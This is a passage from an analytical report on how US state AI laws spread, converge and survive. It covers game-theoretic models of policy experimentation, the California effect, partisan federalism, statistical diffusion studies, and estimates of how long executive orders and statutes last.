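A state's payoff is 1 if the policy it ends up with has succeeded, minus a penalty for the distance between that policy and the state's ideal, minus k if the state experimented. In the paper's numerical example, p is 1/3, k is 1/4, and the penalty is the distance squared.

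A state on its own would experiment, because the expected gain of 1/3 exceeds the cost of 1/4. Two identical states would not both experiment. If A experiments, B's own success helps B only when A fails, which has probability p(1 − p) = 2/9. This is less than the cost of 1/4, so B waits and copies. Yet the states' combined payoff would be higher if both experimented, since each success could benefit two states.

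Disagreement reduces free-riding. If B dislikes A's policy, then B's own success is useful even when A also succeeds, because B can avoid the policy it dislikes. With both policies at the states' ideal points, B experiments when

p(1 − p) + p²h² ≥ k

which works out at h ≥ 0.5. States at least that far apart both experiment with the policies they like best.

When two states are moderately close, with the distance h between their ideal policies between 0.24 and 0.5, each moves its policy past its own ideal and away from the other's, to discourage copying and push the other to experiment. At h = 0.3 the two policies end up about 0.83 apart, nearly three times the distance between the ideals. Both states would prefer to stay at their ideals, but neither can commit to doing so. When h is below 0.24, moving away is not worthwhile, so one state experiments and the other waits.

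Legislators seem unlikely to write a law they dislike so that a neighbour will write its own, so this part of the theory deserves the least weight. Free-riding requires much weaker assumptions. The first state to regulate an AI practice pays for the drafting, the lobbying fight and possibly a federal lawsuit, and any other state can then copy the text for free.

### What a future federal rule changes

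Callander and Harstad then change the third step. After the experiments, a national majority picks one state's policy and imposes it on both. If only one policy succeeded, the majority picks that one. If both succeeded or both failed, it picks the one closer to its own view, which the states cannot predict exactly. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament, in which the winner's only prize is keeping its own policy.

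The prospect of a federal rule changes a state's incentive to experiment in two ways. If the other state's experiment fails, a state that succeeds is protected from having the failed policy forced on it. If both succeed, a state's own success counts only half the time, because the majority may still pick the other state's policy. The protection matters more when experiments usually fail, meaning when the probability of success, p, is below 1/2.

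With p = 1/3 and h = 0.3, the distance between the two policies falls from about 0.83 to 0.56. Once h exceeds 0.41, the states choose policies closer together than their ideal points, each hoping to win over the national majority. In this example the federal rule makes the states better off only when h is below 0.35, so whenever it brings their policies closer together than their ideal points, they would do better without it.

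In a 2015 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Callander called federal guidance "integral to having the laboratories working to their maximum effect". The model supports a narrower claim, because states do better without the federal rule when p, the chance that an experiment succeeds, is 1/2 or more. An extension to many states gives the same result whenever the number of states is at least 1/p, so with fifty states a uniform rule could help only if each experiment had less than a 2% chance of success. The exception is when states gain a lot simply from having the same policy, which is roughly what AI companies argue when they complain about a patchwork of state laws.

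The tournament also depends on the federal rule being based on state laws. If a moratorium overrides state rules without replacing them, no state's law can become the federal rule, so a legislature that expects a moratorium has less reason to experiment. A federal statute modelled on state frontier laws would give legislatures more reason to experiment, because each could hope its own law would be the model.

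When states are far apart, how far each moves towards the middle depends on how well it can predict the national majority's view. The wider the range of possible majorities, the less a state gains by compromising in advance. If control of Washington keeps switching between parties that disagree about AI, states therefore have less reason to converge on a rule that either party might adopt.

### The California effect and the race to the bottom

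Companies can also spread one state's rule to the rest of the country without any other legislature acting. David Vogel named this the California effect, and *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) describes how it works between countries. A company that exports to a large, strict market has to meet that market's standard. Once it has adapted its products, it would rather make one version than two, and it gains an advantage over rivals at home if they have to meet the same standard. So it lobbies for the strict rule at home, often alongside campaigners who want it on principle.

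The company follows the strict rule everywhere when running a second, looser version costs more per year (V) than it saves (S).

Suppose a frontier developer has one model, and the strict state requires a safety framework, a risk assessment and accident reports. Meeting these requirements costs $10 million a year, however many people use the model. A looser version for other states would cost $25 million a year for separate testing and hosting and a way to keep users apart, and it would save perhaps $1 million in paperwork.

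A hypothetical company sells hiring software to 1,000 employers, 150 of them in the strict state. That state requires a yearly bias audit for each employer, which costs $20,000. Auditing only those 150 employers instead of all 1,000 saves $17 million, but maintaining two settings in the software costs $2 million. The company earns $50,000 a year from each employer before audit costs.

| Choice | Yearly cost to the frontier developer | Yearly cost to the hiring software company |
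| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the strict rule everywhere | $10 million | $20 million |
| Run two versions | $34 million | $5 million |
| Leave the strict state | $400 million in lost profit | $7.5 million in lost profit |

All these figures are invented, but the contrast between the two companies comes from how the duties work. Frontier duties attach mostly to the model, so complying in one more state adds little cost, and the frontier developer follows the strict rule nationwide. Audit duties attach to each customer, so complying where the law doesn't require it is expensive, and the hiring software company uses one setting where audits are required and another elsewhere.

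A small state with a strict audit law could end up with fewer products and no influence elsewhere. If only 15 of the employers were in the strict state, offering two versions would cost the software company $2.3 million and leaving the state would cost it $750,000, so it would leave.

The June 2026 export controls were a rough test of V for frontier models, because Anthropic could not quickly separate one group of users from the rest. With more warning, a company could probably build a way to do this, so V is lower over a year than over a weekend.

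The California effect is also weaker for duties that delay a release. If the strict state required a two-month outside evaluation before launch, a developer could launch elsewhere first. S would then include two months of revenue from the other states, which could easily exceed $25 million. Disclosure duties should therefore spread through the California effect more readily than pre-release approval requirements.

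Past findings are mixed in a way that fits this account. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* finds evidence consistent with the effect for car emission standards, which apply to a product. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) found that California had at best a minor influence on US states' overall spending on pollution control.

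The opposing race-to-the-bottom argument is that states weaken their rules to attract or keep companies, neighbouring states do the same, and protections fall below what voters want. The standard example is corporate law. A company chartered in one state can do business in all of them, so states competed for chartering revenue by relaxing their requirements, and Delaware won. Vogel and Kagan report that most scholars have found little support for such a race in environmental rules, partly because compliance is a small share of most firms' costs. They cite Debora Spar and David Yoffie, who argue that a race requires similar products or inputs, large differences between jurisdictions, and low costs of moving.

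The Delaware case depends on companies keeping their home state's charter wherever they operate. But a developer that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin still has customers in California, so a California AI law that covers anyone selling to residents still applies to it. States have more reason to compete over data centres, because developers can choose almost any location before building them.

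A weaker version of the argument still holds. Legislators who fear that companies will leave may pass milder laws than they would like, even if the fear is mistaken. This is hard to detect because nobody can observe the laws they would otherwise have passed.

### Partisan federalism

None of these models gives political parties a role of their own, although parties have reason to care who controls the federal government. In *Partisan Federalism*, Bulman-Pozen (2014) argues that states resist federal policy mainly because the other party is in power in Washington. The party out of power uses the states it controls to sue, to pass laws that Washington rejects, and to resist federal programmes from within.

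Her stem-cell example is close to the AI case. A Republican president barred federal funding for embryonic stem cell research by executive directive. Democratic officials in eight states then passed laws to encourage and fund it, and the next Democratic president brought federal policy into line with those laws. The states had kept the Democrats' policy going while the party was out of power in Washington.

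For AI, this predicts that different states will be the most active when the presidency changes parties. Democratic states should do more under Trump and less under a Democratic successor, while Republican states should do the reverse. It does not predict that Democrats would repeal laws already passed, and most would probably stay in force because of the repeal hurdle.

The record so far only partly fits Bulman-Pozen's prediction. Democratic governors signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act after Trump revoked Biden's order. But California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Colorado passed its AI act, while Biden was still president, so opposition to Trump cannot explain those bills. The mostly Republican state suits against OpenAI do not fit either. Bulman-Pozen does not claim that partisanship is the only reason states act. The prediction will be harder to test from January 2027, when Trump will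 still be president and Democrats will control Congress.

In Callander and Harstad's model, h can also be read as the gap between Republican and Democratic states. If that gap is wide enough, neither side finds the other's experiments worth copying. State AI laws could then converge within each party's states but stay different between the parties, and a national average would hide both trends.

### Predictions for state AI laws

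| Theory | What should happen to state AI laws | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Laws that worked spread under any president, especially among moderate states | Laws spread just as fast before anyone has applied them |
| Imitation | Smaller states copy the text of a larger state they admire | The size and standing of the first state make no difference |
| Coercion | Fewer new laws during federal threats, few repeals, and a recovery when the threats end | States that depend on federal grants pass as many laws as richer states do |
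| Callander and Harstad's tournament | States pass more laws when they expect Congress to adopt one of them, and fewer when they expect a moratorium | The expected content of federal law makes no difference |
| California effect | Frontier developers follow the strictest disclosure rule nationwide, while hiring software varies by state | Developers run different safety practices in different states |
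| Race to the bottom | States weaken their laws as neighbours do, and the laws converge on weak rules | States add duties while their neighbours have none, and keep them |
| Partisan federalism | The most active states change when the presidency changes parties | The same states lead under presidents of both parties |

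## Statistical studies and experiments on how state laws spread

Political scientists were measuring how laws spread between states decades before states passed laws on AI. In 1969 Jack Walker scored each state on how early it had adopted 88 programmes. He also looked for groups of states that tended to adopt in the same order, and checked whether those states were neighbours. Virginia Gray objected in 1973 that a single score combines policies and periods that are hard to compare, since a state can be early on civil rights and late on welfare. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) credit such objections with shifting research from which states are innovative in general to how a particular policy spreads.

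Gray's model assumes that officials from states that have a law meet officials from states that lack it, and that some of these meetings lead to an adoption. If A states out of 48 have the law, the number of new adoptions in a year is proportional to A × (48 − A). That product is 176 when 4 states have the law, 576 when 24 do, and 176 again when 44 do, so the total number of adoptions follows an S-shaped curve over time. The same curve can arise without any contact between states, so researchers had to follow each state year by year to test whether contact mattered.

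### The yearly hazard

Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, did this with event history analysis, a method that researchers in other fields were already using to study events such as deaths and job changes. A state contributes one observation for each year in which it could still adopt the policy, and leaves the data once it adopts. The method estimates the hazard rate, the chance that state i adopts in year t if it has not done so already:

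h(i, t) = P(i adopts in year t | i has not adopted before t)

Berry and Berry assumed that the hazard depends on a weighted sum of facts about the state in that year:

h(i, t) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are facts such as average income, the state's financial health and the number of neighbouring states with a lottery. The weights b are estimated from the data. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of −2 gives about 2%.

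Their data cover the 48 contiguous states from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery, to 1986. That makes about 900 state-years, of which 3% contain an adoption. Each neighbour that already has a lottery adds 0.25 to the sum. For a state with average income, finances and religious make-up, in a year when voters elect a governor, the formula becomes

h = Φ(−2.22 + 0.25n)

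where n is the number of neighbours with a lottery. Lotteries are popular, and legislators are less likely to launch one in other years of the governor's term. The coefficients give these chances over a four-year term:

| Year of the term | No neighbour has a lottery | Four neighbours have one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year after the election | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Each of the two middle years | 0.7% | 7.3% |
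| Election year | 1.3% | 11% |
| Adopts at some point in the term | 2.8% | 25% |

The last row is one minus the product of the chances of not adopting in each year. The neighbours' lotteries make adoption within a term about nine times as likely.

Lotteries are an extreme case, though, because a state without one loses money when its residents buy tickets in a neighbouring state. A state loses nothing comparable when its neighbour regulates hiring software, and it may even gain some business. The finding that neighbours matter for lotteries is therefore weak evidence that they matter for AI laws.

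### Smoking rules and the four mechanisms

Shipan and Volden used the same method to test learning, competition, imitation and coercion against one another. They followed the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to tobacco. In an average year, a city without a given rule had about a 1.5% chance of passing it.

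They could not observe motives, so they chose a measurable proxy for each mechanism. The effects below are changes in the odds of adoption (p divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability of adoption). At probabilities this small, they are almost the same as changes in p.

| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in a city's yearly odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Share of the state's population already covered by other cities' rules | Up 49% for each extra 10 percentage points |
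| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own | Down 33% for a one-standard-deviation increase |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city has the rule | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state has its own law | Down 26% |
| Coercion | Whether state law bars local rules | Down 94% |

The table shows results from separate tests of each mechanism. When Shipan and Volden put all the mechanisms into one model, the increase associated with imitation fell to roughly 58%, because much of what had looked like imitation was also consistent with learning from the same large city. The coercion effects barely changed.

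They also checked whether their proxy measures fit the theory. Imitation for the sake of status should happen quickly or not at all. The imitation effect fell by almost half when they measured it two years later, while the learning effect fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more and imitated less, but city size made no clear difference to coercion.

The 94% figure is the strongest available measurement of preemption's effect on new laws, but it concerns states overruling cities. A city has no sovereignty under the Constitution, and its state can forbid it to act. The figure is a rough guide to the effect of a federal moratorium, but it doesn't apply to an executive order, which can't preempt state law. The 26% drop is closer to what a federal floor might do, because some of the demand for a local rule goes away once a higher government has passed its own, even where the local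 rule would be legal.

A state preemption law can also prompt local governments to pass rules quickly before it takes effect. Shipan and Volden mention a study of North Carolina, which gave its localities three months to pass smoking rules before a ban on new ones began. The localities passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. If Congress announced a ban on future state AI laws and left a gap before it started, state legislatures might do the same.

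Surprisingly, Shipan and Volden found that cities were somewhat more likely to restrict smoking where the tobacco industry had more lobbyists at the state capitol. They cautiously suggest that campaigners who expected to lose at the state level turned to cities instead. Groups that want AI rules have the same reason to turn to states when Congress or the president opposes such rules.

### Party and distance

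Both of those studies cover the twentieth century. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) collected 602 state policies adopted between the 1950s and 2020 and examined which kind of similarity between states best predicts that one will adopt a policy after another does.

For each state and year, the study takes the third of other states that are closest by some measure, such as distance, and calculates a score from −1 to 1 for whether unusually many of them have the law. Suppose 16 other states have adopted a policy. If 5 of them are among a state's 15 nearest, which is about what chance would produce, the score is 0.01. If 10 are, the score is 0.998. The study does the same for demographic similarity, the Republican share of the presidential vote, and party control of the state government, then puts all the scores into one hazard model.

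In the 1970s the coefficient on distance was 0.36 and the one on vote share was 0.10. By the 2010s the coefficient on distance had barely changed, at 0.42, but the one on vote share had risen to 0.48. Party control, an inconsistent predictor before 2000, had become the strongest, at 0.64. A state might have a 5% chance of adopting a policy in a given year, about the average for recent decades. If unusually many states run by the same party have adopted the policy, raising the state's party-control score from 0 to 1, its chance rises to about 9%. The same increase in its distance score raises the chance to about 7%.

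The gap between the estimates for party and distance is not very large relative to their standard errors (0.11 and 0.08). The change over time is much firmer evidence, and it appeared among both economic and non-economic policies and among both successful and unsuccessful ones.

DellaVigna and Kim tested whether party control appears to matter only because voters in Republican and Democratic states want different laws. When they added survey measures of voters' policy views and data on migration between states, the coefficient on vote share fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while the one on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also looked at states where one party newly gained a trifecta. Since 1990, the yearly chance of adopting policies that lean towards that party has risen by about 2 percentage points in the four years after such a change. There was no such effect between 1950 and 1989.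 The trifecta comparison is their best evidence that party control causes adoption, since their other estimates only describe patterns.

Their case study of Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is relevant to whether federal money can influence states' decisions. Nearly all states, whatever their political leaning, joined within four years of the programme's start in 1966. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering newly eligible adults until 2016 and 90% after that. Republican states mostly held out, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

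So a state can turn down a very generous federal offer when its governing party dislikes the policy. Under the BEAD threat, states would instead have to give up AI laws to get money, and this evidence suggests Democratic states would be the least likely to comply. Republican states might comply, but the effect of the money would be hard to see because some of them would have passed fewer AI duties anyway.

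DellaVigna and Kim also simulated how a policy that California introduced in 2000 would spread. With coefficients from the 1990s, it spread through the West and to demographically similar states such as Florida. With coefficients from the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. If AI laws spread like the average recent policy, a California rule would probably be adopted by a bloc of similar states rather than become a national standard. Adoption has also become faster overall, but only the share of laws that reach 11 to 20 states within a decade has grown, not the share that reach more than 20.

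None of these estimates includes the president. In this model, a new administration in Washington changes nothing until voters change who runs the states.

### When Congress debates and does not legislate

*Top-Down Federalism* (McCann, Shipan and Volden, 2015) comes closest to directly testing the federal signal, by examining whether state legislatures respond to congressional hearings and to bills that never become law. It counts 501 such activities on tobacco and health between 1975 and 2000 (98 days of hearings and 403 bills). During the same period, 40 states restricted smoking in government buildings and 32 did so in restaurants.

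McCann and colleagues found that, on average, a busy year in Congress did not change the odds of state adoption in the following year. There were good reasons to expect an effect in either direction. State legislators might learn from debate in Congress that an issue is important and popular, and find draft solutions there. They might also decide to wait, since a federal law could soon make their work pointless.

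The effect varied by type of legislature. Political scientists call a legislature "professional" when its members' pay, days in session and staff come close to those of Congress. In highly professional legislatures, a rise in congressional activity equivalent to one extra four-day hearing raised the odds of adoption the next year by about 50%. In states with the least professional legislatures, such as New Hampshire and South Dakota, the same rise cut the odds of a restaurant law by about 30% but made no clear difference to rules for government buildings. States with many health lobbyists also responded more strongly to congressional activity.

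If this also applies to AI, the long argument in Congress over preemption may have encouraged well-staffed legislatures such as California's to act while giving part-time legislatures a reason to wait. The states active on AI would then increasingly be those with large legislative staffs, whatever Congress finally did.

The evidence has two weaknesses for this purpose. McCann and colleagues chose to study federal activity on the health effects of smoking, so the signal from Congress mostly favoured regulation, and they did not study a Congress trying to stop the states. For presidents, they found only two executive orders on tobacco and thirteen mentions in State of the Union addresses across the whole period. Adding these made no real difference to the results, but two orders are a thin basis for any conclusion.

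Congress and the states were also more active in the same years. McCann and colleagues treat that as a shared response to events, and measure the federal signal by what happened a year later. The same caution applies to AI, because a new chatbot or a scandal can prompt bills in Congress and the states in the same month without either influencing the other.

### Do officials learn from the other party?

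Adoption data can't show whether one government copied another or both arrived at the same policy independently. *How do public officials learn about policy* points out that this is also true of governments of the same party, since their voters tend to share interests and demands. Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher randomly chooses what each official sees.

*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments run within national surveys of American local officials. Each official read a short description of a zoning or home foreclosure policy that another community had tried, and could then ask to learn more. Officials ideologically opposed to the policy were less interested in learning more, but the gap narrowed when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded or that members of the official's own party had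 adopted it elsewhere. Officials who would normally favour the policy were also less willing to learn about it from the other party.

Butler and Pereira's *How Does Partisanship Influence Policy Diffusion?* distinguishes two reasons a party label might matter. Officials may use the label as a shortcut for information about the policy, in which case better information should weaken its effect. Or they may simply copy fellow party members, in which case more information should change nothing. The finding that evidence of success reduced ideological resistance fits the first explanation better but doesn't rule out the second.

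These findings suggest that the first results from enforcing AI laws could influence other states. Proof that a state's disclosure rule had caught a dangerous fault could interest legislators who dislike the rule in principle. A similar law in a Republican state might persuade other Republicans more than evidence from California would. But the experiments measured local officials' interest in policy descriptions, on subjects much less prominent than AI. They did not test whether officials would vote for a policy, or how they would respond to pressure from the White House.

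### Studies of state AI bills

Research on AI laws is recent, and most of it covers bills and votes, because too few states have had the same AI law long enough for researchers to fit a good hazard model.

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied which states adopted AI policy and how individual legislators voted, separating consumer protection bills from economic development bills. Democrats and more liberal legislators were more likely to support the consumer protection bills. States made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising. Grossmann adds, in an interview with Parinandi for the Niskanen Center, a think tank (*Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in?*), that a state's institutional capacity also shapes where consumer protection rules appear. This fits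 the smoking results on professional legislatures.

The economic finding makes the effect of federal pressure harder to judge. If a recession began while the administration was threatening states, they might pass fewer AI laws because of the recession rather than the threats.

AI policymaking looked bipartisan at first but later became polarised. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) uses case studies and a survey to examine how this happened. DellaVigna and Kim found a parallel in public health. State vaccination rules adopted since 1980 spread among neighbouring and demographically similar states, with no sign of a party effect, while state COVID-19 rules followed party control. An issue that becomes prominent now may divide the parties much faster than it would have forty years ago.

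Party differences on AI were visible by 2023 and 2024. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, which draws on bills from 43 states, describes Republicans as tending towards minimal regulation and growth, and Democrats as favouring proactive regulation with ethical safeguards. Republican states still intervene in AI, including through lawsuits over chatbots. Party seems to influence what kind of AI rule a state writes more than whether it writes one.

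Text-reuse studies detect copying more directly than adoption dates can, by using a computer to find long matching passages in different bills. The American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility (ACLU and CNTR, 2026) applied computational methods to 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions. They reported that legislators often borrow and refine one another's language, which links proposals that would otherwise seem separate. Matching language is better evidence of contact between states than the number of states with AI laws, because two legislatures are very unlikely to write the same long definition by accident.

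Matching text still doesn't show who influenced whom, because two legislatures may both have copied a paragraph from a lobbyist's model bill. DellaVigna and Kim name such "copy-and-paste" legislation as a possible reason for the growing role of party in how laws spread. Matching text is also a poor measure of whether two laws impose the same duties. "A developer shall publish its framework within 30 days" and "A developer may publish its framework within 30 days" share eight of their nine words, but only the first requires the developer to publish.

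Most state AI bills fail. A Virginia Commonwealth University report counted nearly 900 AI bills proposed in the states between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 passed. A study of bills therefore shows what legislators wanted to propose, but only the bills that passed, about one in six, show what companies had to do.

### What adoption data miss

Researchers mostly study policies that spread. DellaVigna and Kim leave out of their hazard model any policy that ended with fewer than five adopters, because there is little to estimate. California's and New York's frontier laws would fall below that cutoff even if Illinois's bill were counted. If federal pressure stopped a type of law after two states had adopted it, that law would never enter the data, and the remaining policies would make states look more resistant to federal pressure than they are.

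A second problem is that nearly all of these studies record only whether a state has adopted a law. Their main source, a database of more than 700 state policies, does not record when a state rescinds a law, because its compilers consider this rare. A study using such data would count Colorado as an adopter in 2024 and then drop it from the set of states that could still adopt. It would miss Colorado's 2026 rewrite of its AI act, which removed the duties that had made the law important. Gilardi notes that researchers can also study how the abandonment of policies spreads, but few have done so.

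How researchers code state laws can also change whether party appears to matter. If they record only whether a state has any AI law, party will hardly matter, because almost every state has one. If they record whether companies must test hiring software for discrimination, the parties will probably look far apart. Kim's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, examines the content and alignment of AI bills in all 50 states from 2017 to 2025, as well as their emergence. This is the better approach, though it takes far more reading and judgement than yes-or-no coding.

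The biggest gap in this research is how states respond to a hostile federal government. The studies of AI bills stop in 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how Trump's December 2025 order affected state legislatures. A researcher could compare states that depend heavily on BEAD money with states that don't, before and after the order, and could count bills that died in committee as well as laws. Even then, the numbers would be small. If each of 50 states had a 10% chance per year of passing a given kind of AI law, five would pass one in an average year, give or take about two. A threat that halved the chance would reduce that to two or three, but a year with so few laws could easily happen without a threat.

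## How long executive orders and statutes last

Survival studies follow a policy after a government adopts it, which is where studies of how laws spread usually stop. They use much the same year-by-year method, but the hazard rate measures revocation, repeal or amendment instead of adoption. Orders and laws still in force when the data end count as having lasted at least that long, because leaving them out would make policies look shorter-lived than they are.

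### Executive orders

Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) applies survival analysis to executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Her model combines fixed facts about each order, such as whether the president's party controlled Congress at signing, with facts that change, such as how far the current president's views are from the signer's. She argues that presidents revoke orders they disagree with, and that orders signed under unified government (one party holding the presidency and both chambers) are more vulnerable to revocation because the signer had less need to compromise. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she adds that orders written during conflict between the branches last longer partly because they tend to be of higher quality and to have wider agreement behind them.

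In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) corrected an earlier dataset of executive orders and extended it to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. The original data listed the wrong revoking president for 65 orders. Fixing such errors changed the results little, but the choice of control variables mattered a lot. Their supplement shows that the estimated effect of divided government could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. About 23% of the revocations in the original data came from a single order, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 to cancel more than 360 old orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. The result that held up best was that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of presidents they disagree with.

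Lowande and Poznansky then used a simpler measure, whether a president revoked the order during the next full presidential term. On average, the chance was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signer's party had controlled Congress. Excluding ceremonial orders, 74% of the orders in the data have never been revoked.

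So the average order is less fragile than its reputation suggests, but it is also routine, and new presidents choose a few orders to revoke. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's when he took office in 2017. Joe Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, even though he signed it while Republicans held the House, which on Thrower's account should have made it a little safer. Orders are also revoked without a change of party. In Lowande and Poznansky's data, more than half of revocations came from presidents of the signer's own party, and in 29% of cases the president revoked an order of his own.

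Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws under unified government. If a Democrat takes office in January 2029, the order will have both risk factors, and its chance of revocation in that term would be roughly 15 to 20% by these estimates. That is surely too low for an order this prominent and partisan.

*Between Two Fires* found that half of all executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were later altered. Of all orders, 31% were revoked, 21% were amended and 9% were superseded, with some in more than one group. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress or high public disapproval, and this effect was strongest for large changes. Trump will face a Democratic Congress from January 2027, so this evidence suggests he will make fewer big changes to existing AI orders, including his own. It doesn't cover changes made by other means, such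 as the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter on export licences.

How long an order lasts also depends on what it does. Some orders sell, release, move or set aside something the government controls, and a successor can't easily reverse the result. Sold land is hard to reclaim, for example, and declassified documents can't become secret again. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the rest. Such orders made up more than half of the total until the early 1950s but have made up about a fifth since Reagan, so the long-run record makes today's orders look more durable than they are.

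Lowande and Poznansky treat orders that create task forces or ask for recommendations as easy to reverse, and most of what Biden and Trump ordered on AI is of that kind. The threat to states' broadband money could be harder to undo. If the Commerce Department withheld a state's share of BEAD and the government spent it on something else, the state would still be without the money even if a later president revoked the order.

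### Federal programmes and major laws

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examined the federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress commonly restructures or ends them. Programmes were most at risk when the party make-up of the sitting Congress differed substantially from that of the Congress that created them. Spending on programmes also changed a good deal after enactment.

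The political scientist Eric Patashnik, citing this research in an interview with the Niskanen Center, put the chance that a programme changes form or ends at 4 to 5% a year during its first ten years, when programmes are most vulnerable. That compounds to 15 to 19% over a four-year term and between a third and two-fifths over a decade. The four-year figure isn't directly comparable with the 11% for executive orders, because it includes reorganisations that leave a programme running, while the 11% counts only outright revocation.

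Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied why Congress leaves some significant federal laws in their original form and soon changes others. They looked at conditions when the law passed, in particular divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and the Senate. As Lowande and Poznansky summarise the argument, complex laws are more likely to change because nobody knows their effects at the start, and divisive laws are easier for later majorities to reopen.

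This is nearly the reverse of Thrower's account of executive orders, in which conflict produces a text that lasts. The difference may be that a president who expects resistance can moderate an order and still write all of it, while two chambers that disagree have to negotiate a shared text and may settle on wording that neither side much likes. A party that controls the whole legislature can avoid disagreement between the chambers, but its AI statutes will usually still be complex.

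### How states abandon and amend policies

There is less evidence on state policy. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, compared pairs of states, using welfare-to-work rules in all 50 states from 1997 to 2002. When both states had the same policy and it failed in one, the other became much more likely to abandon it. A policy counted as a failure if it had poor results in getting welfare recipients into jobs, reducing the number of people on welfare, or reducing poverty. The effect was larger between ideologically similar states and in states with more professional legislatures. Volden went further in the Batten School's announcement of the research, saying that states learn this way "only if they have highly professional state legislatures".

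Welfare policy suits this kind of learning because every state reports comparable numbers. States have no such numbers for laws that require AI developers to publish safety frameworks. These laws are meant to prevent rare disasters, and a year without a disaster is normal with or without them. Compliance costs are easier to see than benefits, so legislators in other states will probably hear that an AI law is expensive before they learn whether it works.

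Three-strikes laws, which impose long sentences for a third serious conviction, spread quickly. Twenty-four states passed one between 1993 and 1995. Karch and Cravens studied the adoptions and later amendments in *Rapid Diffusion and Policy Reform* (2014), and summarised the results in *States are less likely to reform “three strikes” laws* (2015). They found that conservative states were more likely to adopt the laws, especially those with larger African-American populations, as were states with a prison officers' union. States with high rates of violent crime were no more likely than others to adopt them.

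Different factors explain the amendments. States were more likely to change their law if their neighbours had done so or if their finances were weak. Ideology still mattered, but less than before. How much a state had used its law mattered a great deal. Some states hardly applied theirs, while others lengthened thousands of sentences. Heavy users with many private prisons or a prison officers' union were especially unlikely to amend, because the prisons and unions gained from the law and lobbied to keep it.

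Laws that spread quickly can end up being revised because legislators pass them before anyone has seen the results. They passed three-strikes laws partly in reaction to shocking crimes, such as the murder of 12-year-old Polly Klaas in California, and states adopted similar laws whether or not they had an unusual crime problem. The costs of longer sentences came years later. But Karch and Cravens studied only this one policy, so they can't show that states amend laws that spread quickly more often than laws that spread slowly. Revision can also take a long time. California passed its law in 1994, and voters narrowed it in 2012 after several failed attempts.

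An AI law that spread quickly after a scandal could follow the same path, and whether it lasts might depend on who profits from it. Firms that test or audit AI systems would have a reason to defend a law requiring tests and audits. In a related model in *Persistent unilateral action*, a president's executive order can strengthen a weak interest group and soften opposition, making the policy harder to reverse. Such support takes time to build. Colorado replaced its AI act before the original duties had started, so few firms could have come to depend on them.

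### A worked example with three risks

A state AI law can lose force when the state legislature narrows it, a court blocks it, or Congress preempts it. Statisticians call these competing risks because the first to happen can prevent the others from being observed. A count of court defeats would leave out Colorado's AI act, which the legislature rewrote, although the Justice Department's lawsuit may have contributed to that decision.

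The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that in each year a law has a 10% chance that its own legislature narrows its main duties, a 5% chance that a court blocks it, and a 10% chance that Congress displaces it with a ceiling or a moratorium. If the three risks are independent, the chance of getting through a year is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.77

and the chance of getting through the two years from January 2027 to January 2029, when the next president takes office, is 0.77², or 59%. Compounding each risk separately gives 19%, 10% and 19%. These add up to 48%, but the true loss is 41%, because the sum counts some laws more than once.

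The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Yearly risk | Range tried | Chance the law is intact in January 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own legislature narrows it | 4% to 20% | 67% to 47% |
| Court blocks it | 2% to 10% | 63% to 53% |
| Congress displaces it | 2% to 30% | 70% to 36% |

The assumption about Congress affects the result most only because its plausible range is so wide, since adding five points to any one of the risks lowers the result by about six points. The range for legislative change runs from the lower of Patashnik's figures for federal programmes to a value that allows for a state that can rewrite a law in one session. There is hardly a rate to estimate for Congress, because both years fall within a single Congress, which will either pass a preemption statute or not.

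Congress also differs from the other two because it can displace every state's law at once. Suppose three states have similar laws and the original assumptions hold. If Congress's decision covers all three, the chance that none of the laws is intact in January 2029 is 21%. If the same 10% risk applied to each state separately, the chance would be 7%. Passing the law in more states therefore protects well against a hostile legislature or judge in one of them, but very little against Congress.

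### From federal programmes to state technology law

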